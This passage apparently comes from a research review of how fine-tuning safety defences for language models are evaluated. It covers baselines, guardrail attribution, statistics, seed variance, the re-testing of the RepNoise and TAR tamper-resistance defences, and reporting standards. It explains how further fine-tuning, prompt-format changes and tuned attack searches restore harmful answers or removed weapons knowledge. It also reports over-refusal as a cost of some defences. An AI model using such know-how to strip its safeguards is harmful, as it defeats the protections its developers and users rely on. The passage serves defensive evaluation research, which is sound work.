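Kim and colleagues also propose a method of their own, which keeps a running average of the model's weights during training:

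average after step t = η × (average after step t − 1) + (1 − η) × (weights after step t)

The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old average to keep. The averaging is meant to smooth out abrupt changes and keep the model close to its safe starting point. The method needs no safety data and little extra computing.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after training on Dolly. A-GEM is a competing method that uses safety examples to block any training step that would make the model perform worse on them. The last two columns use prompts from WildJailbreak, the collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them.

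| Method | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, default settings | 15.96% | 57.50% | 80.48% |
| Plain fine-tuning, best settings | 4.62% | 48.85% | 74.76% |
| Weight averaging | 2.50% | 37.25% | 80.00% |
| A-GEM | 0.58% | 43.90% | 67.62% |

(Another table in the paper gives 2.70% for weight averaging on AdvBench, a difference of one answer.)

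Weight averaging did well here, but the printed formula doesn't fully explain why. The paper's best result on Dolly used η = 0.25. If the average is kept separate from the training, the original weights make up less than a millionth of it after ten steps, and one pass through Dolly takes hundreds. If each training step starts from the average instead, the formula shrinks every step by a quarter, which amounts to a slightly lower learning rate. Neither version seems enough to cut harmful answers from 83 to 14, so the experiments may have used a different rule from the printed one.

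The method's advantage also varied by model. On Qwen2.5-3B, weight averaging led to more harmful answers than better settings did on WildJailbreak's disguised requests (70.55% against 66.70%), but far fewer on AdvBench (3.08% against 13.27%).

### What a better baseline implies

If a paper reports that its defence lowers harmful answers from 16% to 5%, but compares it only with plain fine-tuning at default settings, plain fine-tuning with better settings might have achieved the same reduction. Many defences work by limiting how far the weights move, as a lower learning rate does. The defence may still add something, but only a comparison with well-tuned plain fine-tuning can show how much.

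Kim and colleagues' results also support the view that some trade-offs are avoidable. On Dolly, the best settings gave a safer model on AdvBench and a higher MT-Bench score than the default settings, so the defaults lost safety without gaining usefulness. At least part of the safety loss in this experiment was avoidable, although Chen and colleagues open their theoretical paper by saying that fine-tuning "inevitably" reduces safety. The choice of data also matters. After default fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Orca, the model gave no harmful answers to AdvBench.

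Other work supports the advice about learning rates. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005, and suggests a lower rate as a simple way to reduce the damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the part of Dolly it had ranked most dangerous to safety. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the harmful-answer rate was 13.9%, much lower than at higher learning rates. The evidence on batch size is less consistent. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20, so a smaller batch was not always worse.

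However, tuning did not remove the whole cost. The figure of about 5% is for AdvBench's blunt commands, and the tuned Llama model still gave harmful answers to almost half of WildJailbreak's disguised requests. It also answered fewer harmless prompts, 74.76% compared with 80.48% before. These percentages are consistent with a test of 210 prompts, so the drop would be only 12 answers and could be chance. But the same score also fell by 8.6 points on Qwen and 5.2 points on Phi-3, which makes a real increase in over-refusal more likely.

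The paper's results tables also leave out results for the starting models. Lyu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-Chat, before fine-tuning, gave one harmful answer to the 520 AdvBench prompts. Even if they judged the answers somewhat differently, 24 harmful answers after careful tuning probably still indicate a loss of safety.

Tuning can also make a baseline look better than it is. If researchers try many settings and keep the one with the fewest harmful answers on the test prompts, some of its advantage will be luck. They can avoid this by choosing settings on separate prompts or by task accuracy, which is how Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose SafeLoRA checkpoints.

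### When rivals get less tuning

Researchers usually know their own method best and try more settings for it than for its rivals. In *DataShield*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find risky examples in fine-tuning data and either remove them or exclude the risky passages from training. The method represents safe and unsafe answers by directions in a model's internal activity. Wu and colleagues tried several numbers of directions and kept 16, which gave the best results on Alpaca and Dolly, the datasets they also used in their main comparison. They ran the rival methods at default settings. Every method removed or masked 20% of the data, but another share might have suited some rivals better.

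A rival can also be at a disadvantage because it lacks information. TOSS, the main rival for masking passages, uses reference models to mark risky pieces of text. In the main comparison, it could not use the model that would later be fine-tuned, but in a second comparison it could. The table gives average harmful-answer rates on HEx-PHI for four models fine-tuned on Dolly, calculated from the paper's results.

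| Information available to TOSS | TOSS | DataShield (masking) | DataShield's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models only | 41.1% | 9.5% | 31.6 points |
| The model to be fine-tuned | 20.3% | 9.5% | 10.8 points |

The first comparison is useful to a developer who wants to filter a dataset once and reuse it for many models, and the second to a developer with a single model in mind. In the first comparison, TOSS left two of the four models less safe than plain fine-tuning did. A competing method that does worse than no defence may be running under conditions its designers didn't intend.

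### Comparing different operating points

Even when defences are tuned equally, researchers have to choose which operating point of each to publish. The table shows invented trade-off curves for two defences, A and B, at four strengths.

| Over-refusal rate | Harmful-answer rate with A | Harmful-answer rate with B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 16% |
| 10% | 6% | 8% |
| 20% | 5% | 3% |
| 40% | 4% | 1% |

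A paper proposing A could compare A's third setting with B's second and report harmful-answer rates of 5% for A and 8% for B. A paper proposing B could compare B's third setting with A's second and report 3% for B and 6% for A. All four numbers would be accurate, and each paper's own method would have the lower rate. But that method would also refuse twice as many harmless prompts as the other, and readers won't know this if the paper leaves out over-refusal.

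A fairer comparison holds the over-refusal rate fixed. At a rate of 10%, defence A gives fewer harmful answers, and at 20%, defence B does. The curves of harmful answers against over-refusal cross, so neither defence is better at every rate, and researchers who compare them at only one rate can still pick the rate that favours their method. Readers who can see both curves can choose the better defence for the over-refusal rate they are willing to accept.

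Ham and colleagues, for example, tried three to five settings for most rival methods and chose the one they thought best balanced safety and accuracy. These are two of the settings they tried for SafeLoRA and for Antidote, which switches off weights that it links to harmful answers.

| Rival and setting | Harmful-answer rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLoRA, threshold 0.6 (chosen) | 26.0% | 72.8% |
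| SafeLoRA, threshold 0.7 | 21.6% | 69.3% |
| Antidote, ratio 0.05 (chosen) | 25.3% | 74.7% |
| Antidote, ratio 0.01 | 20.6% | 72.1% |

At the chosen settings, SafeLoRA and Antidote were almost equally safe. If Ham and colleagues had raised SafeLoRA's threshold to 0.7 and left Antidote unchanged, SafeLoRA would have been 3.7 points safer. If they had changed only Antidote's ratio, Antidote would have been 5.4 points safer. Neither change would have undermined the paper's main result, since the new defence had a harmful-answer rate of 8.4% and an accuracy of 77.5% in the same experiment.

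The strength of weight averaging matters in the same way. With η = 0.4, Kim and colleagues' model gave no harmful answers to AdvBench, but its MT-Bench score was 3.29, compared with 4.33 at η = 0.25. A paper could claim the safety of the first setting and the usefulness of the second, although no single model had both.

### Refusals that a defence did not cause

A defence can also get credit for refusals that come from another part of the system. A guardrail is a separate program that reads each request before the model does and blocks it if it looks harmful. The model can also refuse because of its own safety training, and most papers report only the combined result.

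Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two kinds of refusal separately. Their guardrail always replied with the same fixed sentence, so they could identify its refusals exactly. A language-model judge then counted the model's own refusals among the requests that the guardrail had let through. They calculated

guardrail's share = guardrail refusals ÷ (guardrail refusals + model refusals)

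They placed WildGuard, a text classifier, in front of two open models that accept both text and images. Each test used 100 harmful requests.

| What the guardrail read | Guardrail refusals | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
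| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

All three tests used the same guardrail, models and requests, and they would look identical in an ordinary results table. The last test could not happen in real use, where an attacker would send only the disguised version, but it can happen in research because test data often includes both versions of a request and the testing code can give the guardrail the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that several published codebases make this mistake possible, but they found no published results inflated by it.

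The share measures refusals, not the harm that a guardrail prevents. In one of the tests with disguised requests, WildGuard blocked 28 requests and the model refused another 34. The model gave 57 harmful answers without the guardrail and 48 with it. The guardrail prevented only about nine harmful answers because many of the requests it blocked would not have led to a harmful answer anyway. Crediting it with all 62 refusals would greatly exaggerate its effect. When WildGuard read the original requests, the number of harmful answers fell to one.

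The same mistake inflated the results of ECSO, an add-on defence that has the model check its answer and rewrite it if necessary. In its best result, ECSO cut the rate of harmful answers by 63 percentage points. When ECSO was given only what an attacker would send, that reduction shrank to three points, which could be chance. SemanticSmooth, which compares the model's answers to several reworded versions of a request, cut the rate from 57% to 2% in one test, whichever input it was given.

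Fine-tuning defences change the model itself, so researchers can't separate the refusals in this way. They can instead test the model on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. If the original model already responds safely to 95 of 100 harmful prompts, a defended model that refuses all 100 has improved on only five. The comparison needs harmless prompts too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Google's Gemini models, the set-up with the best safety score refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests.

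### Why "no significant drop" is not "no drop"

Papers often report no significant drop in capability after a defence. This means only that chance could explain the measured difference. The true loss could still be a few points, as it could in the invented result where accuracy stayed at 70%.

Suppose a test has 560 questions and a model gets about half of them right. If the scores before and after the defence came from two independent sets of 560 questions, the 95% margin of error for the change would be

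1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 560) = 5.9 percentage points

A measured change of zero would then be compatible with a true loss of more than five points.

Giving both models the same questions usually narrows this margin, and the number of changed answers shows by how much. Let b be the number of questions that the model got right before and wrong after, c the number that it got wrong before and right after, and n the total. The change in accuracy is (c − b) ÷ n, and when b and c are similar, the margin is about

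1.96 × √(b + c) ÷ n

If 10% of the answers change, b + c is 56 and the margin is 2.6 points. Questions with the same result both times add nothing to the uncertainty, so the margin is smaller when fewer answers change.

Suppose the model loses 31 correct answers and gains 25. Its accuracy falls from 50.0% to 48.9%, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 1.5. The drop is not statistically significant, but a true loss of three points would fit the data well.

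The average also does not show the 31 questions that the model can no longer answer. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) similarly proposes that fine-tuning methods should limit how often safety gets worse instead of controlling only average safety.

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no loss. A contradiction is less likely when the benchmark has fewer questions, so a paper can make a drop "not significant" by using a smaller benchmark. With 100 questions, a model could lose eight correct answers and gain two, a six-point drop, and the result would still not be significant at the usual 5% level.

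A non-inferiority test reverses the usual assumption of no difference. Before the experiment, researchers set the largest loss they would accept, called the margin (Δ). They then assume that the true loss is at least Δ and test whether the data contradict that. The defence passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in performance lies above −Δ.

In the example with 560 questions, the interval reaches down to a loss of 3.7 points. The defence would pass with a margin of five points and fail with a margin of two. Failing would show only that the experiment hasn't ruled out a loss of more than two points. The researchers have to fix the margin beforehand, because otherwise they could look at the result and choose a margin of four.

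A strict margin needs a large test. Suppose the defence causes no loss and 10% of the answers change, either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. To have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below two percentage points, the researchers would need nearly 2,000 questions. If they compared two independent scores at 50% accuracy, they would need nearly 10,000.

A paper can also describe usefulness as preserved when there is a small but real loss. With the version of DataShield that removes whole examples, Wu and colleagues' average score for following instructions fell only from 68.1% to 67.7%, but it fell for all four models on both datasets. If the method had no real effect and the eight results were independent, the chance of all eight falling would be 1 in 256. The results share test questions, so the true odds are less extreme, but a small loss is still more likely than none.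 Seven of the eight drops are exactly 0.4 points, which is unusually regular for such a score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that plain fine-tuning scores slightly higher and attribute this to its use of the full training set. They could have set a margin of one point in advance and tested whether the loss was small enough to accept.

If each new defence is allowed to lose two points compared with the previous one, five defences in a row could each pass the test while the model loses ten points in total. Comparing every defence with the same well-tuned, undefended model prevents this.

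## Repeat runs and independent re-tests

Many published safety scores come from training a model once and testing it once. Repeating the test on the same model can show whether the score stays the same. Repeating the training with another seed can show whether it produces an equally safe model. A repeat by another team, with its own code and choices, can show whether that team reaches the same conclusion.

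### The same test on the same model

A model's answers can vary because the program that runs it picks each next word partly at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much. If the model gives word i a score of zᵢ, the program picks that word with probability

exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

where the sum runs over all the words it could pick. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the word with the highest score. At 0.7, a word that leads its only rival by one point wins about 81% of the time. If one of those words opens a refusal and the other a harmful answer, the same model will refuse on some runs and comply on others.

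Fraser and colleagues measured this variation in their 2025 experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an Alpaca sample of the same size (14,624 examples each), using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Saving a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data gave them 100 checkpoints, and a control experiment added another 50. They tested every checkpoint on the 440 basic SORRY-Bench prompts at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. For some models, they ran the test at 0.7 five times.

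Scores varied between tests of the same model weights, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the starting models. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user in one test and produced racist abuse in another. Fraser and colleagues warn that chance variation between tests could change how a researcher interprets a result.

The Llama models' average harmfulness was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. But the scores of individual Llama models overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one could have found the opposite effect. Testing at temperature 0 makes a score easier to repeat, but it can understate how often users get harmful answers when they choose a higher temperature.

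### The same training with another seed

The largest gap, about 40 of the 440 prompts, was between harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82 for Llama models after four passes through Dolly. Fraser and colleagues attribute the gap to the seed, but they seem to have measured it at a temperature of 0.7, so some of it may come from randomness in the answers.

A larger prompt set can't remove the variation between seeds, because it only measures each trained model more precisely. More training runs can. Suppose that changing the seed moves a defence's harmful-answer rate with a standard deviation of three percentage points (an invented figure). If researchers run two such defences n times each, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their averages is

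1.96 × 3 × √(2 ÷ n)

The margin is 8.3 points with one run each and 3.7 points with five. So a five-point lead could easily be chance in a paper with single runs, but would be fairly good evidence of a real difference in a paper with five. In practice, researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation from their own few runs, which widens the margin somewhat.

Repeat runs also help in judging small effects, such as the one in the control experiment, where the team trained the Llama model on its own answers. With the Dolly questions, the model became slightly safer after one pass but ended slightly less safe than it began.

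Cost limits how often researchers repeat their runs. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's paid service, at $37.95 per run on Dolly and $17.42 per run on Alpaca, and they tried several seeds only on Alpaca. Fine-tuning made this model less harmful, whereas it made the open models more harmful. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards during or after training, whose effect outsiders can't separate from that of the data. The main experiment covers only two small models, one prompt set and English.

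### Two defences that claimed to resist tampering

Variation between seeds matters even more for tamper resistance, because an attacker whose training run fails can try again. If a defence holds in a share q of training runs, the chance that it holds in all k independent runs is qᵏ. A defence that holds in 80% of runs could have a good average result, but it would survive five attempts only 33% of the time.

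Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, propose a defence known as RepNoise, which tries to remove the information a model would need to relearn harmful behaviour. Its training minimises

ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent

The first term is the model's loss on harmless text, which preserves its ordinary abilities. The second measures how far its internal responses to harmful text are from random noise. The third is its loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training increase this loss. The constants α and β weight the last two terms. After further training on 10,000 harmful examples, the defended Llama-2-7b-Chat scored 0.12 or 0.13 for harmfulness, compared with about 0.73 for the undefended model. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the method is very sensitive to the seed and that they did not average results over several seeds.

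Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, propose TAR, which rehearses attacks during the defence's own training. It minimises

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack of up to 64 training steps, and E is an average over such attacks. L_TR is low when the safeguard survives, L_retain is low when the model keeps its other abilities, and the two λs weight these aims. The main version of the method removes knowledge related to weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Removal succeeds if accuracy is near 25%, the score expected from guessing. The first version of the paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of further training.

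### Another team repeats the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested both defences on the models that the defences' developers had released. They used only the kinds of attack that the developers said the defences covered, and checked their own versions of the methods with both original teams.

| What changed | RepNoise | TAR (biosecurity) |
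|---|---|---|
| Seed (five runs per test) | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model | The worst run of each of three tests recovered more than 60% accuracy |
| Training program | The defended model became as vulnerable as the undefended one | Attacks generally became more consistent and successful |
| Prompt format, without further training | Not part of the re-test | Accuracy of the first release rose from about 25% to over 45% |
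| Training data unrelated to the removed material | Harmful answers largely returned | Accuracy largely returned |

A small change in the training schedule also made attacks on TAR succeed consistently.

For both defences, the original figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found when they varied only the seed, so the figures were not mistakes. The original RepNoise code kept the training examples in a fixed order and always chose the most likely next word. Anyone who reran it would get the same score each time, which hid how much the result depended on the order of the examples.

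If a model had lost a piece of knowledge, training on data without that knowledge should not bring it back. Qi and colleagues conclude from the results with unrelated data that the information probably remained in the models and that "unlearning" may be the wrong word for what the defences achieve.

Their re-test also found that a revised release of TAR was no longer vulnerable to a change of prompt format but had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. TAR also did notably worse on a wider range of tasks than the original paper had tested, and it answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

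Averaging results across attack settings also made TAR look stronger in the original paper, since an attacker needs only one setting that works. The paper tested 28 settings on biosecurity, 20 of which were variations of the same training on the same dataset. Two settings used another form of fine-tuning that largely broke the safeguard, as the original team had also found, but they made up only 7% of the average.

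A single seed can decide which of two defences ranks higher. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, a later paper by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), proposes a rival defence called BECON and tests RepNoise with three seeds. RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91, and it beat BECON only with the first seed. Nguyen and colleagues have an interest in the comparison, but the spread fits what Qi and colleagues and RepNoise's own developers reported.

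### How the TAR team replied

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the main findings in a revised version of their paper and traced two of them to faults in their own work. The data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of the material that TAR was supposed to remove. After they cleaned the data and trained new models, changing the prompt format no longer recovered the knowledge. A widely used software library had also been replacing their random seeds with a default one, so their tests had covered only data orderings already used in TAR's training.

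With that fault corrected, resistance was consistent for 500 steps of further training in nearly all the tests, but varied from seed to seed at 1,000. The revised paper makes a narrower claim of resistance to "hundreds of steps" and averages each attack over three seeds. Within that limit, the defense has a substantial effect on biosecurity, where accuracy after an attack averaged 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model.

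The revised paper is less clear about how TAR affects benign capabilities. The abstract says that TAR preserves them, but the results show that accuracy on the unrelated parts of MMLU fell by an average of 10.6 points, which the main text calls a trade-off.

| Knowledge removed | Other MMLU subjects, before TAR | Other MMLU subjects, after TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% | 56.5% |
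| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% |

A second version of TAR, which protects refusals instead of removing knowledge, had a smaller benefit. After further training, it gave harmful answers 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before any attack, it scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, while the ordinary model scored 8.1.

### Following harm as training continues

Even a test with many seeds can be misleading if it stops too early. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) varied only the length of the attack. They first examined 15 defences and found two broad strategies. One is to try to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour, and the other is to let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process.

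In both groups, the developer prepares the model for a limited attack. The defence may protect against changes up to a certain size, simulate a short attack during training as TAR does, scramble the internal responses the model has at the time, or make the model lose capability as it learns harmful behaviour. Nothing enforces the protection after release. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that enough further training would take a model beyond the conditions its defence covered.

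They applied six of the defences to four open models and trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They used three learning rates, which gave 72 runs, and tested each run at 21 checkpoints. StrongREJECT's judge scored the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts from 0 to 1, and 600 multiple-choice questions measured capability. The undefended models went through the same training.

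In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaging 0.372. A useful defence could still let harmfulness rise a little, so the comparison with the undefended model is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so the defences had almost no effect in that setting.

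Other models gave more varied results. These four runs all used the highest learning rate.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness | Capability, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B with Vaccine | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 45.1% → 53.7% |
| Zephyr-7B with CTRAP | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with VAA | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 45.5% → 25.5% |
| Zephyr-7B with VAA | Never above 0.069 | 42.5% → 37.8% |

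The Llama-2 run is the worst outcome for a defender, because the model became both more harmful and more capable. The extra training may have restored some ability that the defence had removed. In the Qwen3 run, the final model gave fewer harmful answers than when it was most harmful, but its capability had fallen to about chance on four-option questions. A harmfulness score alone would make this look like a partial recovery of safety.

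VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception to the general pattern. It kept harmfulness low at all three learning rates. But even before any attack, the defence lowered capability from 66.4% in the undefended model to 42.5% in the defended one.

Each run used only one seed, so the differences between defences are less certain than the overall rise. The study also used only one dataset and did not test RepNoise or any other defence that works mainly by removing harmful information. It stopped after three passes, and VAA's protection might not last through a fourth.

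### The same search for every model

Defences are hard to compare because papers test them differently. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) examined 24 recent defences and found that more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence had used.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same first author, attempts to provide a common test. One of its figures covers the original papers on four defences: TAR, Vaccine, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity. The figure marks which of three safety measures and three capability tests each paper used. No two papers share any of these safety measures, and none of the capability tests appears in all four. The figure is selective, since it leaves out HarmBench, which the TAR team used,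 but it shows why readers can't rank these defences from their published scores.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against nine kinds of tampering attack. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings, for 7,560 trials in all. It kept the setting with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the search can select models that comply with harmful requests but are no longer capable enough to help with them. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the search optimized only for harmfulness.

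The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller searches on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave similar or higher scores.

The highest score from hundreds of trials is slightly exaggerated, because the winning setting is usually a lucky one. The limit on capability loss is also imprecise, because MMLU-Pro accuracy came from 560 questions. At that sample size, a score of 45% has a margin of error of about four points, nearly as large as the 4.5-point loss the limit allows. Neither problem could explain scores as high as these, but both are reasons not to read much into a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between models.

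TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the only clear improvement, but it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack from about 45% to about 18%. Eight points of this loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The loss is far larger than the 10.6 points that Tamirisa and colleagues found on MMLU, though the two teams may not have tested the same version of TAR. CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, kept MMLU-Pro accuracy at about 45%, but its average score under malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as with no defence.

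Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the original papers' default settings. On the Llama models, CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing among ten options. Even so, the average score after malicious attacks was at least 0.70. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left that average within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

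### Claimed and re-tested resistance

Papers often measure tamper resistance by the number of training steps a defence can withstand. Hossain and colleagues cite a review led by Stephen Casper, who is also one of their co-authors. The review found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while in other teams' tests the best methods withstood only several hundred. The gap was similar for TAR, which was claimed to withstand 5,000 steps but consistently withstood only 500.

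However, the amount of training in a step varies. In three of the TAR tests that Qi and colleagues repeated, 1,000 steps covered 32,000 or 64,000 examples, counting repeats. The run in *A Few Steps Further* had more than three times as many steps (3,375) but covered only 27,000 examples. A claim about steps means little unless the paper also gives the batch size and learning rate.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of an attacker's expense. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in one paper probably cost about $200. At that rate, 5,000 steps would cost $100 and 500 steps would cost $10. Larger models cost more to train, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size.

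### Defences built for weaker threats

Some of these methods were not designed for an attacker with unlimited access to the weights. Zloczower and colleagues point out that several come from research on fine-tuning services, where the customer uploads data and the provider runs the training. The provider can limit the training steps and screen the data, so resistance to a short attack could be enough.

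Hossain and colleagues tested Booster and a version of TAR with at most 64 training steps and with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. They also searched for better settings for the defences, as they had for the attacks.

| Defence and model | StrongREJECT score, default settings | StrongREJECT score, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
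| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Tuning also reduced the capability loss in five of six cases. For Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the loss on MMLU-Pro fell from 14 points to eight. The default settings had therefore made the defences look weaker and more damaging to capability than they needed to be. Against the full-strength attack, every version still scored at least 0.82. The search tuned the defences only for the weak attack, so it doesn't show whether tuning for the full-strength one would have helped.

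Qi and colleagues also argue that limited protection is useful, provided that a paper states the limits. They compare it to a safe, whose rating may certify only that it withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A defence that fails against a determined attacker could still prevent accidents when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data. In TamperBench, CRL did not change the average score under malicious attacks, but after harmless fine-tuning the average was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it.

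## Reporting standards that would show the costs

Readers can learn a lot from a limited result if the paper states its limits. Several groups have proposed what papers should report, and four of these proposals are especially relevant to defences.

### What the proposals ask for

Beyer and colleagues, writing for people who publish attacks and defences, want every defence paper to report both harmful answers and over-refusal, use several popular judges and check a sample of answers by hand. They also want the makers of new prompt sets to publish a small, fixed development split. Researchers could then try out ideas without having to choose their own subset, and would use the full set for their main claims. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers might come to accept results from the split alone.

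They also want papers to include often unreported technical settings. In their test of one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of message template, numerical precision and text filter. It fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. If researchers tested a defence and its rival with different settings, the settings alone could produce a gap of 14 percentage points or more.

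Khan and Hadfield-Menell focus on scoring. They want papers to report the judge model's name, version, settings, instructions, rubric, scale and cutoff, along with evidence that it is accurate. They also recommend a sensitivity analysis to check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable ways of scoring. How well a result holds up also depends on the prompts. In their experiment, changing the scorer moved unsafe rates least on prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and most on prompts from HarmEval, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. HarmEval's makers had filtered its prompts with a toxicity classifier.

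*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader proposal. It reviews 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and is the review mentioned earlier that found little use of statistical tests. About 53% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures what its makers say it measures. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness. The percentages are approximate because agreement was moderate when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce).

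Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist covering definitions, unrelated influences on the score, choice of test items, reused data, leakage, statistics, error analysis and validity. They suggest that authors publish the completed checklist as an appendix and give a reason for every item they skip. They illustrate it with GSM8K, the maths test used in many defence papers. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but say that leakage has probably raised scores over time and that claims about "logical reasoning" need more care.

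Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim instead of the test. They ask what the claim is about, whether the researchers measured that same thing and, if they didn't, what connects the two. Suppose a model's GSM8K accuracy is the same before and after safety training. This result could support three claims of increasing breadth:

- **"Accuracy on school maths problems did not fall."** This is almost exactly what the researchers measured. They need to show only that the problems are varied enough and resemble those in real use.
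- **"Accuracy on university maths did not fall."** This is a different measurable skill, so they need evidence that GSM8K scores predict it.
- **"General capabilities are intact."** Nobody can measure this directly, so they need evidence from many kinds of test.

An imperfect test can therefore still support a narrow claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* presents the same questions to policymakers.

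### Where they agree and differ

All four groups want authors to show how they produced a score and to claim no more than it supports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommended practices from 52 studies and also found agreement in the wider literature that reporting is weak. But in those studies, "evaluation" meant anything from a narrow performance test to an assessment of risks to society. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and found no single protocol that covers several aspects of safety and is used consistently for the leading models.

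The groups disagree about how much to standardise. Beyer and colleagues want common judges, fixed splits and mandatory rules for safety research. Khan and Hadfield-Menell would let researchers choose any benchmark and judge, as long as they show that the choice suits the claim. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist, while Salaudeen and colleagues warn that no single checklist can settle every question of validity. The last two positions are compatible, because a completed checklist helps readers see what the researchers did even if it can't establish that they did enough.

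Only Beyer and colleagues specifically recommend that every defence paper report over-refusal. A team could follow the other three proposals carefully without testing any harmless requests, as long as it claimed nothing about such requests.

### A minimum results table

The table below combines these proposals with the measurements covered in earlier sections, using invented figures. In this example, a team compares its new safety training method with a simple remedy, ordinary refusal training with some harmless examples mixed in, and tries the same number of settings for both.

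A typical paper might report only that its method cut harmful answers to blunt requests from 20% to 2% and left maths accuracy unchanged at 70%.

| Result (invented) | Starting model | Simple remedy | New method | Error it can expose | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 400 blunt requests | 20.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | No gain over a simple remedy | One answer per prompt |
| Same answers, second judge | 17.0% | 4.5% | 2.5% | A gain that depends on the judge | Judging only |
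| Harmful answers, 400 reworded requests | 32.0% | 15.0% | 11.0% | Easy or leaked prompts | One answer per prompt |
| Harmful answers found by people, 200 of the reworded requests | 33.0% | 15.5% | 16.0% | A judge misled by a new style | Two or three days of reading |
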